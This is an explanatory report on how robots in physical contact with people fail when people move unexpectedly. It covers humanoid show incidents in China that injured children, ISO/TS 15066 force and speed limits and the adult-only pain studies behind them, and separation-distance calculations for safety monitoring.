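# Robot Control and Unexpected Human Behaviour in Physical Contact

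## What is unexpected human behaviour, and how can it make a robot cause harm?

Physical human-robot interaction is any situation in which a robot and a person touch or could touch. It includes factory arms that hand parts to a worker, exoskeletons that move a patient's leg, security robots that patrol shopping centres and humanoids that dance for a crowd. The designers of these robots have to make assumptions about how people move, such as how fast a hand can travel, which way a pedestrian will turn and whether somebody in the way will step aside. Unexpected behaviour is human movement that the robot's model of people rules out or treats as very unlikely. A robot that is safe around people who move as its designers assumed can still hurt somebody who moves differently.

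Some accidents happen before any such model is used. On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot in a blue clown wig was performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, China, when its spinning kick hit a small boy in the abdomen. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), from China News Weekly (中国新闻周刊), gives the best account of the setting: the park had put up no hard barrier, and many children were watching from close by. Johnson (2026), in *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park*, describes the video. The robot throws a few punches, turns in a circle, raises its leg and hits a child standing nearby. It then takes a few steps back and stands still for some seconds before backing away again. Chinese state media reported that the park paused the show and that the boy was not seriously hurt. His mother complained that staff were slow to respond, according to The Online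 Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026). The robot was probably a G1, which is about four feet tall and made by the Chinese company Unitree.

Accounts differ on who or what was in control. The parents said that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous, according to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, describes such shows as displays of moves programmed in advance. Both accounts may well be true. Robots like this one usually combine remote control with stored moves, according to TechRadar's *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, so a member of staff could have steered the robot and started a kick that then ran as recorded. Accounts also differ on what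 the boy did. Lim says he leaned in close before the kick, while Futurism says he was simply standing in the wrong place. The AI Incident Database's public entry, *Incident 1536*, says the exact cause has not been established.

The assumption that failed was simply that the space within reach of the robot's leg would stay empty, and nobody had enforced it. A small boy getting close to a robot in a clown wig is not surprising. None of these accounts describes the robot predicting where spectators would go and planning around them, so the accident is poor evidence about planners that do.

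### Where assumptions about people enter

A robot that takes people into account repeats four steps many times a second: sensing, prediction, planning and motor control. Designers build an assumption about people into each step.

The robot first measures its surroundings with cameras, laser scanners or depth sensors, and software picks out the people and estimates where their heads, trunks and hands are. Engineers usually assume that a person will look roughly like the people in the software's training images and that nothing will block the view. The software may not recognise somebody as a person if they are crouching, lying on the floor or half hidden behind a parent.

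Prediction methods use those measurements to forecast how people will move. The simplest method assumes that everyone will keep moving as they are now; more elaborate ones learn from recordings what people usually do next. Suppose a hand is 60 centimetres from a robot arm and moving towards it at 0.2 metres per second. The simplest method predicts that the hand will be 10 centimetres closer in half a second. If the person instead lunges at 2 metres per second, the hand reaches the arm in 0.3 seconds, before that half second is over.

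The planner then picks a path that avoids the predicted positions and still completes the task. If it weighs each possible position by its probability, a position forecast as nearly impossible hardly affects the path, and the robot may go straight through it. Many planners also rely on people to cooperate by stepping aside or by holding still during a handover.

Motor control, the last step, converts the path into torques at the joints. A conventional controller treats any force that pushes the arm off its path as a disturbance and adds torque to cancel it. This works well against friction but badly when the force comes from a person. If somebody holds the arm five centimetres off course, a controller that acts like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre pushes back with 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram object.

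An error early in the chain carries through to later steps, because the planner has no information about a person the sensors missed. Toddlers are difficult at every step of the chain because they are short, unsteady and quick to change direction. In 2016 an autonomous security robot, five feet tall and weighing 300 pounds, reportedly knocked down and ran over a 16-month-old in a Californian shopping centre (Farber, 2016, *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*). In a remote-controlled show, the operator largely performs the first three steps mentally and makes the assumptions involved.

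### Five kinds of unexpected behaviour

People can depart from a robot's model in quite different ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The most familiar kind of unexpected behaviour is a sudden voluntary movement, such as a lunge, a grab for a falling cup or a dodge. In February 2026 a humanoid and an elderly spectator collided at a shopping centre in Chengdu. According to 中国新闻周刊, the robot left its preset path, moved towards the crowd and knocked over a person who could not get out of the way in time. Witnesses quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* said the spectator ran into the robot while trying to avoid it. If they are right, a sensible attempt to dodge led to the contact. A planner that expects people to dodge must also predict which way they will move.

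Involuntary motion is rapid movement that a person does not choose, such as a startle reaction or a spasm. For example, the leg muscles of a patient in an exoskeleton may contract violently halfway through a step. Many prediction methods try to infer what a person intends, but the patient's intentions do not indicate how the leg will move next. The robot itself may cause involuntary motion, since a quick or noisy movement can startle the person beside it.

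Another kind of unexpected behaviour is habitual but atypical movement, which is normal for a given person but rare in the data or assumptions behind the robot. An autistic child may flap their hands when excited. A person with a tremor reaches for an object along a path that a model of smooth reaching would class as noise. Neither movement is sudden or out of character, and the person's family would not be surprised by it.

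Misuse covers grabbing, hitting, climbing on or throwing the robot. Children do this readily, and IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* reports on Japanese researchers who responded by giving a robot a way to escape from them. When a child throws a small robot, the child's arm supplies the energy, so a cap on the motors does not soften the impact if the robot hits someone's head.

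The remaining kind, failure to respond as expected, involves no movement. On 12 November 2025 a kindergarten group stood around a humanoid at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. The robot, controlled by a staff member, came closer, took two steps forward and spun with its leg raised, and its foot hit a five-year-old girl in the mouth. She lost four teeth, two of them during later treatment. 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026) reports that her mother, who had watched the surveillance video several times, said the girl had not moved. According to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026), a museum official said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance, and local authorities said that the robot was still in testing and rehearsal. Many adults would have stepped back from an advancing robot, but a five-year-old whose teachers have placed her there to watch has good reason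 to stay where she is.

### Unpredictable, or just missing from the data?

"Unexpected" behaviour covers two kinds of behaviour that need different solutions. Some behaviour is strictly unpredictable, because no amount of observation would let a robot foresee exactly when a person will sneeze, stumble or have a spasm. Other behaviour is regular, but nobody recorded it. Hand-flapping, for example, is rhythmic, and a few minutes of video of one particular child might be enough to forecast it fairly well. A model trained on adult factory workers will keep getting it wrong, however many more factory workers the engineers add to the training data.

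More data of the right kind therefore helps with movements missing from the existing data, but does little for movements that are unpredictable. Engineers can still measure the limits of unpredictable movements. The onset of a spasm may be impossible to forecast, but its top speed and the distance it moves a limb can be measured, and a robot that allows for both does not need to forecast the onset. These limits also come from measurements of people. If the researchers who set them measured only healthy adults, the limits are based on incomplete data too.

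The Xiangyang girl belongs at the far end of this scale. Standing still is about the easiest human behaviour to predict, and a model that extended her current motion would have predicted her position correctly. Adding the assumption that children move out of the way would have made the prediction worse.

### What happens at the moment of contact

The amount of harm depends a good deal on the type of contact. Transient contact is the brief first impact, during which force peaks. Quasi-static contact is the sustained pressing or squeezing that follows. In constrained contact, also called clamping, the body part is trapped, for instance against a wall or a table, and cannot recoil. These categories overlap. For example, a hand caught between a robot arm and a table is first hit and then squeezed, and is constrained throughout.

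A rough model of the first impact treats the contact as a spring of stiffness $k$. If the robot and the body part meet at relative speed $v$, the peak force is

$$F = v\sqrt{k\mu}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

where $m_H$ is the effective mass of the body part and $m_R$ is the reflected mass, the mass that the robot presents at the point and in the direction of the impact. Doubling the speed doubles the peak, whereas doubling the robot's mass raises it by 41 per cent at most. Trapping the body part amounts to making $m_H$ enormous, because the wall behind it holds it in place. If both masses are 4 kilograms, $\mu$ goes from 2 to 4 kilograms and the peak force rises by about 41 per cent.

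The force of a sustained squeeze depends on how hard the motors can push, not on the robot's speed or mass. Futurism puts the joint torque of the G1 at over 100 newton-metres. At the end of a half-metre lever, 100 newton-metres produces 200 newtons, about the weight of a 20-kilogram object, for as long as the motor keeps pushing. Slowing a robot down therefore softens a blow but does not weaken a squeeze. The boy in Urumqi took a transient blow and could fold backwards, with nothing reported behind him, whereas a child under a 300-pound robot is caught between the machine and the floor.

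### Keeping distance and limiting harm

Speed and separation monitoring means keeping enough distance for the robot to stop before a person can reach it. The robot measures how far away the nearest person is and slows or stops as the gap shrinks. If it needs half a second to detect somebody and come to rest, and people approach at no more than 2 metres per second, it has to begin stopping when they are still a metre away, and earlier if it is moving towards them. The method works for heavy and fast machines because it does not rely on contact being gentle. It can fail if a person moves faster than assumed, and it is useless for a robot whose job is to touch people.

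Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps its force, pressure or energy below set limits, which vary with the part of the body. Designers make the moving parts light, round off and pad the edges, cap speed and torque, and add sensors so that the robot gives way when it meets resistance. Such a robot does not have to predict when somebody will touch it. However, these measures make it weaker and slower, and how well they protect a person depends on how well the limits suit that person.

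Show operators use rough versions of both methods. Huang Nan, a pseudonym for the head of operations at a Chinese amusement park, told 中国新闻周刊 that his park bans large, fast movements while its robots interact with children, and that staff must move the crowd back before any big move. He added that the industry has no common standard and that such precautions depend on how conscientious each operator is. For a spinning kick, clearing the crowd is the only practical option, because making the kick slow and weak enough to be harmless on contact would defeat its purpose.

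### What "robust" can mean

Engineers often call a robot robust to unexpected behaviour, and they may mean any of three things by it.

The strictest meaning is that the robot stays safe for every movement within a bound, such as no hand moving faster than 2 metres per second. This guarantee is especially useful for people who move atypically, because it holds however odd their movements look, but it doesn't cover any movement outside the bound. Designers can't just choose a very high bound, because at 4 metres per second the one-metre gap in the example above becomes two, and in a small room the robot would hardly ever move.

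Under a statistical guarantee, the robot is safe with a stated probability, such as 99 per cent. This usually gives the robot more freedom to work, because it doesn't have to prepare for movements that almost never occur. But that probability is an average over a population of people and situations. It could mean that everyone faces a 1 per cent risk in each encounter, or that ninety-nine people in a hundred are safe and the hundredth is in danger every time.

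A robot can also be robust by failing safely, which means going into a state in which it does little or no harm when an assumption proves false or a part malfunctions. After a G1 humanoid grabbed a student in the Chinese city of Xi'an, an expert named Gao, quoted in eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns*, thought the cause of the malfunction mattered less than why the robot could still reach a person once it had begun to behave abnormally. For an arm bolted to a bench, the safe state is usually a full stop. A walking robot that cuts its motors falls over, possibly onto somebody, but keeping them running may be no safer. The Online Citizen reports that earlier in 2026 another G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd, thrashed its limbs on the ground and gave a man a bloody nose.

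## How hard may a robot touch a person, and on whom were the limits measured?

To use power and force limiting, someone must first decide how much force is too much. For industrial robots, engineers usually take the figures from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. It sets a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each region of the body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace these limits to their origins and note that ISO carried them over unchanged into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot installations.

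Earlier rules did not set separate limits for each part of the body. The 2006 edition of ISO 10218 let a robot work with people if it kept its tool speed to at most 0.25 metres per second, its power to 80 watts or its static force to 150 newtons. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) called these conditions unnecessarily restrictive. They were also lax for some parts of the body, since 150 newtons is more than twice what ISO/TS 15066 now allows against the face.

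### Force, pressure and energy

Force is the total push on the body, and pressure is that push divided by the area it acts on. Both need limits, because a wide, padded plate spreads its force and could crush somebody's chest without exceeding a pressure limit, and a screwdriver could jab somebody hard without exceeding a force limit.

ISO/TS 15066 limits both force and pressure. On the back of the hand, it allows 140 newtons of sustained force and a pressure of about 190 newtons per square centimetre. An edge that touches only 0.2 square centimetres of skin reaches the pressure limit at 38 newtons, well below the force limit. Zanella and colleagues point out that a larger contact area therefore lets the robot move proportionally faster. On these figures, that holds only up to about 0.74 square centimetres, beyond which the force limit is reached first. Fitting a thin gripper to a carefully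 rounded arm also removes much of the benefit of the rounding.

Energy is the work that the contact does in compressing the body. If tissue behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$, a force $F$ stores energy $F^2/2k$. The specification lists the hand's stiffness as 75 newtons per millimetre, so the hand stores 0.13 joules at its limit of 140 newtons. The abdomen has a lower force limit, 110 newtons, but its stiffness is only 10 newtons per millimetre, so at that limit it stores 0.6 joules, more than four times as much as the hand.

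Energy is convenient for engineers because a robot can calculate its own kinetic energy as it moves, without knowing what shape will touch whom. But energy predicts pain badly. Zanella and colleagues compare a needle, which causes sharp pain, with a foam ball that delivers the same energy but causes little or none.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

An engineer can set a robot's speed much more easily than the force of an accidental collision, so the force limit has to become a speed limit. ISO/TS 15066 does this with the spring model from the previous section; its term for the reflected mass $m_R$ is the robot's effective mass. Suppose that the body part is at rest when the robot hits it. The force peaks when the spring is shortest, which is the instant when both masses move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives that common speed:

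$$v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R + m_H}\, v$$

At that instant the two masses together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The spring holds the difference:

$$\frac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}$$

Putting in the largest permitted force and solving for speed gives

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

Whether the hand then bounces off or moves along with the robot doesn't affect the peak force, because that peak has already passed. ISO/TS 15066 reaches the same formula by assuming a fully inelastic collision, an assumption Zanella and colleagues consider unrealistic and unnecessary.

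*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) gives the constants for each body region. For impacts shorter than half a second, most regions have a limit of twice the sustained force, which is 280 newtons for both the hand and the chest. If a robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms hits a hand with a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, $\mu$ is 0.57 kilograms and the permitted speed is 1.36 metres per second. The chest is softer, at 25 newtons per millimetre, but its mass of 40 kilograms makes it recoil less, so $\mu$ is 8 kilograms and the permitted speed is 0.63 metres per second.

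| Body region | Sustained force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Permitted speed, free to recoil (m/s) | Permitted speed, trapped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Upper arm | 150 | 30 | 3 | 1.14 | 0.27 |
| Hand | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.36 | 0.16 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Lower leg | 130 | 60 | 75 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

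The speeds in the table are for the same 10-kilogram robot. The "free to recoil" column uses double the sustained limit, except for the face, where the specification allows no increase. The "trapped" column uses the sustained limit and treats the body part as immovable, so $\mu$ equals the robot's mass.

The speed limit for contact with a free hand is high because the hand is easily knocked aside, so trapping makes the most difference there. For contacts that might trap somebody, ISO/TS 15066 lowers the permitted force but still uses the mass of a freely moving hand. In the example, this permits a robot speed of 0.68 metres per second. If the hand is pinned to a table, the same spring model predicts a peak force of nearly 590 newtons at that speed, about four times the limit for sustained contact and twice the limit for brief impacts. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the specification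 may underestimate the risk in such cases, and that the neck, hands and arms are worst affected.

The speed in the formula is the relative speed of robot and person. If somebody lunges chest first at 2 metres per second into a stationary arm, the model predicts a peak force of about 890 newtons, three times the limit. A lighter or softer arm would reduce this force, but a lower robot speed would not, because the arm is already stationary.

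The formula also requires the designer to know which part of the body the robot might hit, which is hard to predict when people move unexpectedly. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for the Franka Emika Panda, a lightweight arm, across many positions and directions of movement. The average limit was 2.2 metres per second for a free hand and 0.22 for a face. A designer who cannot track people has to assume that any contact may be with the face. Allowing for clamping and using ISO's simple estimate of the robot's mass lowers the limit to 0.10 metres per second, which is safe but often too slow for the robot to be worth using.

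That simple estimate takes half the mass of the robot's moving parts and adds the load it carries. The true value depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. The estimate is usually too high, which errs on the side of caution, but in some postures it is too low. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) drove two commercial arms, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, against a measuring device and found that the impact force varied by more than 100 per cent across the workspace. They could predict it much better from speed, distance from the robot's base and height. A single speed limit for the whole workspace will therefore either make the robot slower than necessary in some places or let it exceed the force limit in others.

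### Pain or injury?

ISO/TS 15066 is meant to limit contact to around the onset of pain, the point at which pressure starts to hurt. The rival approach is to allow some pain but no injury.

Using pain as the limit is mainly a cautious choice, because healthy people normally feel pain well before a blow injures them. Researchers can also measure pain in living volunteers. Injury thresholds vary less from person to person, since a fracture does not depend on anyone's judgement of how it feels, but the existing injury figures come mostly from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. Zanella and colleagues note that engineers can learn little from such evidence about mild injuries in living people.

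The argument against setting the limit at the onset of pain is that it makes robots slow. Tests on volunteers suggest that bruising or swelling starts at roughly three times the force that first hurts. In the spring model, permitted speed is proportional to force, so a rule that only prevented these injuries would let robots move about three times as fast. It would also let robots hurt people routinely, which some factory workers might accept but which is hard to defend for a child or a patient who cannot walk away.

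Some early robot researchers took their injury measure from car crashes. The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) scores how strongly a blow accelerates the head and for how long:

$$\mathrm{HIC} = \max_{t_1,\,t_2}\left\{(t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}\right\}$$

Here $a$ is the acceleration of the head in multiples of $g$, the acceleration due to gravity, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the start and end of the interval that gives the highest score. The exponent makes hard blows count disproportionately, so doubling the acceleration multiplies the score by 5.7. It also magnifies errors in units. According to Haddadin and colleagues, two pioneering robotics papers entered acceleration in metres per second squared, which inflates the score by a factor of about 300.

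Haddadin and colleagues had a 14-kilogram robot arm hit a standard dummy at 0.2 to 2 metres per second at the crash-test centre of the German automobile club ADAC. The arm had a reflected mass of about 4 kilograms. All the scores for head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the band that car testers colour green. The researchers then tested heavier industrial robots and concluded that, by the usual car-crash measures, a robot of any mass moving at up to about 2 metres per second poses no threat to a head that is free to move.

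Car crash tests usually start at 10 metres per second, and their designers mainly wanted to separate life-threatening injuries from the rest. The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) also does not measure damage that occurs without accelerating the head. A skull squeezed slowly against a wall hardly accelerates and would score close to zero. Broken teeth, such as the ones the girl in Xiangyang lost, are not counted either.

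For a robot with the same reflected mass of 4 kilograms, the ISO formula permits only 0.16 metres per second against the face and 0.23 against the forehead. The two criteria differ about tenfold on how fast this robot may hit someone's head, but they are compatible because the ISO formula is about pain and the other criterion is about serious injury.

Haddadin and colleagues worried far more about clamping than about free impacts. They cite a report by an American car workers' union in which most robot injuries involved trapped body parts. They also found that even a light robot arm can become seriously dangerous near a singularity, a posture in which small torques at the joints produce a very large force at the hand, as when the elbow is nearly straight. People use the same effect when they lock their arms to push a stalled car.

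### Who took part in the measurements

The pressure limits come from research at the University of Mainz. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) describes the procedure in its summary *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015). The researchers fixed a volunteer's body in position and pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against one of 29 points on it. They increased the force steadily until the volunteer pushed a button to signal pain.

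DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports results from 100 healthy adult volunteers aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. At the chewing muscle, the median pain threshold was 15 newtons, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 9 and 26 newtons. At the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons, with a range of 35 to 102. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds. Age made little difference, though nobody under 18 was tested. The team saw only 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements. They considered pain thresholds a safe limit for clamping healthy people, but warned that the results do not readily transfer to people who are ill.

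ISO/TS 15066 sets its pressure limits at the 75th percentile of these pain thresholds. This is easily misread as the share of people who feel no pain at the limit, when it is the share who already do. The Mainz figures support this. At the chewing muscle, the median volunteer felt pain at a peak pressure of 66 newtons per square centimetre, below the 110 that the specification allows.

Force limits appear to match the onset of pain even less closely. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) clamped 40 healthy men aged 20 to 29 at the same 29 points. They used a hard probe to measure pressure and a wide, soft one to measure force. Each man signalled once when pressure turned into pain and again when he could bear no more. The table below gives the 75th percentile of the men's force readings at a few of the points.

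| Point on the body | Pain begins (N) | Maximum bearable (N) | ISO sustained limit (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 36 | 110 | 65 |
| Shoulder muscle (deltoid) | 59 | 307 | 150 |
| Abdominal muscle | 37 | 149 | 110 |
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 96 | 460 | 140 |
| Thigh muscle | 87 | 261 | 220 |

At almost every point, the ISO limit lies above the force at which pain began and below the most the men could bear. More than three-quarters of them would have felt pain at the limit for the shoulder. Han and colleagues nevertheless suggest that robots could work up to the maximum bearable force and get more done, because hardly anyone bruised even at that force and a specialist judged that nobody needed hospital treatment. But their volunteers were young, rested and fed, had practised telling pressure from pain, and could stop the test at any moment. Being able to stop probably makes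 a good deal of pain bearable, and a person pinned by a malfunctioning robot would not have that option.

All of these volunteers were men, and the limits might be different for women. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, reports that most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 were provisional when ISO published them, and it has run several studies to replace them. Its tests eventually covered 112 volunteers, both men and women, at 28 body points. A pendulum struck the volunteers, and a hand-cranked plunger squeezed them. They wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense up before a blow. The study's doctors refused to allow any tests on the neck muscle, which runs close to vital nerves, so the limit proposed for it is an estimate.

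Men had higher thresholds than women at several points, including the breastbone, abdomen, shoulder muscle and thigh. In the fitted statistical model, the men's threshold for a blunt blow to the breastbone is about 70 per cent higher than the women's. There was no significant difference at the forehead, temple or jaw, but the impact tests there involved only ten women and ten men and could easily have missed one. The researchers then proposed new limits for a workforce that is 70 per cent male. Some of those limits would be too high in a nursery or a care home, where most of the staff are women.

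Fraunhofer IFF warns that engineers who put the new limits into the old formula must also use new stiffness values, because combining the new limits with the old values would give wrong test results and could endanger workers.

Most of this evidence concerns squeezing. The rule that people tolerate twice as much force in a brief impact as in squeezing is only an approximation. In the Fraunhofer tests, the ratio for blunt contact ranged from 1.1 to 2.7, depending on the body point. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han et al., 2024) studied impacts directly. A 13-kilogram pendulum struck the unstrapped upper arms and thighs of 37 volunteers aged 19 to 32, starting at 0.8 metres per second and speeding up until the volunteer felt pain or the pendulum reached 2 metres per second. Again, all the volunteers were men, because too few women applied.

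The force peaked within about 30 to 40 milliseconds, far too fast for a person to pull away. At the upper arm, the 75th percentile for pain was 272 newtons when the striking surface was a rounded cylinder and 168 newtons when it was a wedge whose edge had a radius of 5 millimetres. The Fraunhofer figure for the same muscle is 115 newtons, and the ISO limit is 300 newtons, 2.6 times as high. Differences in method explain part of this spread, since Fraunhofer strapped its volunteers in place, used a smaller contact surface and included women.

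None of the surfaces in these tests was sharp. It would be unethical to cut volunteers to find out when a blade breaks the skin, so researchers have dropped or driven objects into pig tissue and recorded which combinations of mass, speed and shape cause damage. These experiments can't be used to determine when a person would feel pain. The 2024 impact study used results from minipig skin to choose its top speed of 2 metres per second.

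### What changes for a child?

Nobody has established comparable limits for children. None of the studies above recruited anyone under 16, and the effective masses in ISO/TS 15066 also come from measurements of adults. A Disney study measured how hard 28 children squeeze when hugging. Its results are sometimes relevant to the design of soft robots, but they can't be used to set limits on how hard a robot may squeeze a child.

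Scaling down the adult figures is not straightforward either. Suppose a child's chest has an effective mass of 10 kilograms instead of 40 and everything else stays the same. The formula then gives the 10-kilogram robot a speed limit of 0.79 metres per second, higher than the 0.63 for an adult, because a lighter body recoils more easily and the spring compresses less. But when the force peaks, the child's chest is already moving at 0.40 metres per second, compared with 0.13 for the adult's. The formula doesn't account for what happens after that, and a small child shoved that hard may well fall and hit their head on the floor.

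If a child could tolerate only half the force, the permitted speed would be 0.40 metres per second instead of 0.79. Whether a robot should move faster or slower near a child than near an adult therefore depends on how much force a child can tolerate, which nobody has measured. For a trapped child, the formula does not include body mass, only the tolerable force and the stiffness of the tissue, and both are unknown.

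A child's height may matter more than any of this. A typical five-year-old is about 1.1 metres tall, so a robot arm working level with an adult's abdomen is close to the level of the child's face. The table of permitted speeds allows 0.78 metres per second for the abdomen but only 0.14 for the face, before any allowance for children. Designers can account for height now, without new data on pain.

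Children's tissue also differs from adults' in ways that the model's single spring cannot represent. For instance, a young child's skull is thinner and still growing. Zanella and colleagues cite laboratory measurements of the energy that infant skull specimens absorb before they fracture. A robot should stay far below these levels, because they mark the point of severe injury.

Researchers could measure pain in some children. The 2022 study of young men used a scale of drawn faces that doctors also use with children in emergency departments, and many school-age children could probably point to the right face. Toddlers and non-speaking children often could not, and a child who is frightened or eager to please may not say stop in time. Ethics committees would also have good reason to refuse a study that deliberately hurts children to set limits for robots.

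Disabled adults are also missing from the data, though their absence was more avoidable. Han and colleagues excluded anyone with a neurological or musculoskeletal disease or abnormal sensation. This makes sense for measuring pain cleanly, but it leaves out many of the people whose limbs are most likely to move without warning, including some who would not feel an injury as it happened.

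## How can a robot stay safe without predicting what a person will do?

A robot doesn't need to predict where people will go if it can calculate where they could go. In worst-case planning, designers assume that a person may move in any direction at any moment, but never faster than some maximum speed. The robot then moves only if it could stop before anyone could reach it. This also works for a lunge or a spasm, as long as the person doesn't exceed the assumed maximum speed.

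The reachable set is everywhere a person could get to within a given time. A hand with a top speed of 1.6 metres per second can be anywhere within 64 centimetres of its present position after 0.4 seconds. The robot has to keep out of that whole region, even though the hand will end up at only one point in it, so worst-case planning needs a lot of room.

### How much distance is enough?

Speed and separation monitoring is the simplest form of worst-case planning. ISO/TS 15066 calculates the minimum gap between person and robot by adding up everything that can shrink the gap before the robot stands still. Using the terms listed in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors, the distance is

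$$S_p = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The person approaches at speed $v_h$ during the reaction time $T_r$ and the stopping time $T_s$. If the system does not measure their speed, $v_h$ is 1.6 metres per second. The robot continues at speed $v_r$ until it reacts, then covers the braking distance $S_s$. The intrusion distance $C$ allows for a part of the body that gets past the sensor before the sensor responds, such as an arm reaching over a beam at knee height. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

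Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres. The robot covers 0.10 metres before it reacts and 0.15 metres while braking, so the gap must be at least 0.89 metres before any margins are added. A child running towards it at 3 metres per second would cover 1.20 metres, so the gap would have to be at least 1.45 metres.

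If the designers planned for an approach speed of 1.6 metres per second and the child runs at 3, the robot starts to stop when the child is 0.89 metres away, as intended. They collide about 0.23 seconds later, while the robot is still moving at nearly 0.6 metres per second.

The margins can be larger than all the other distances combined. A scanner covering a horizontal plane 20 centimetres above the floor detects ankles but not outstretched arms. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards around machines, therefore adds 1.12 metres. This would increase the walker's 0.89 metres to about 2 metres.

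A robot that brakes slowly needs a larger separation distance because the person keeps approaching until it stops. *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) uses a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.43 seconds, which require 0.85 metres for the person's movement alone. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives a total of only 0.236 metres for a UR10e arm moving at 5 metres per second, but it leaves out the intrusion distance and any error in the person's position, and it assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and 5 centimetres. An arm that brakes evenly from that speed in 0.1 seconds travels 25 centimetres, so a more realistic total would be about 0.44 metres.

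A robot can also slow down as somebody approaches, since a slower robot stops sooner. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) restates the distance rule as a speed limit. If the robot brakes evenly with deceleration $a$, the current gap is $S$, and $C$ stands for all the margins, then

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(S - C)} - aT_r - v_h$$

The robot in the example brakes at 3.3 metres per second squared. With no margins, it may move at up to 1 metre per second when the walker is 0.89 metres away, and up to 0.52 metres per second at 0.5 metres. At 0.16 metres it must already be stopped, because a walker covers that distance before the robot reacts. If its designers plan for the running child, the limit at 0.5 metres falls to 0.19 metres per second.

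### Where do 1.6 and 2.0 metres per second come from?

Both figures come from ISO 13855. The lower, 1.6 metres per second, is a walking speed, and the higher, 2.0, is a speed for hand and arm movements. Engineers first calculate the distance with the higher speed. If the result exceeds 500 millimetres, they may recalculate with the lower speed, but the distance may not be less than 500 millimetres. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a page from a maker of safety equipment, gives the same rule for the 2024 edition. The rule makes sense if a hand can move faster than a person walks, but only over about an arm's length.

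ISO justifies these speeds mainly by experience. *Safety of Machinery* (2019), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of the 2010 ISO text, calls them "time tested and proven in practical experience", and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) repeats the phrase. The 2010 text adds that its data come from industrial use. The standard grew out of a 1998 European one, EN 999, according to *From theory to safe implementation*, an interview published by the sensor manufacturer SICK.

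Neither edition covers running, jumping or falling, the movements that tend to surprise a robot's designers. These movements are also fast, and somebody who trips and drops half a metre reaches 3.1 metres per second.

The 2010 edition used no data on children's approach speeds. It warns that children might move faster and that a sensor might detect them later, and it makes the designer responsible for accounting for this. For light curtains in places where children may be present, it requires the higher approach speed at every distance and at least 75 extra millimetres. If the curtain has to detect a whole body, its lowest beam must also be less than 200 millimetres from the floor, instead of at most 300. With a total stopping time of 0.4 seconds, the extra 75 millimetres raise the speed covered to about 2.2 metres per second, well below a child's running speed. The 2024 edition applies only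 to safeguards for people aged 14 and over.

### How a safety shield checks every movement

A fixed distance suits a machine that repeats one motion behind a light curtain, but a robot that keeps changing its path needs a safety shield to check each new movement. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues developed one, called SARA shield, at the Technical University of Munich and describe it in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). It sits between the program that chooses the robot's movements and the controller that carries them out. On their real robot, it ran about 167 times a second.

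In each cycle, the shield starts its plan with the next small step of the intended trajectory, the movement the program requested. It then adds a failsafe trajectory, a prepared braking manoeuvre that stays on the same path, so the plan always ends with the robot at a full stop.

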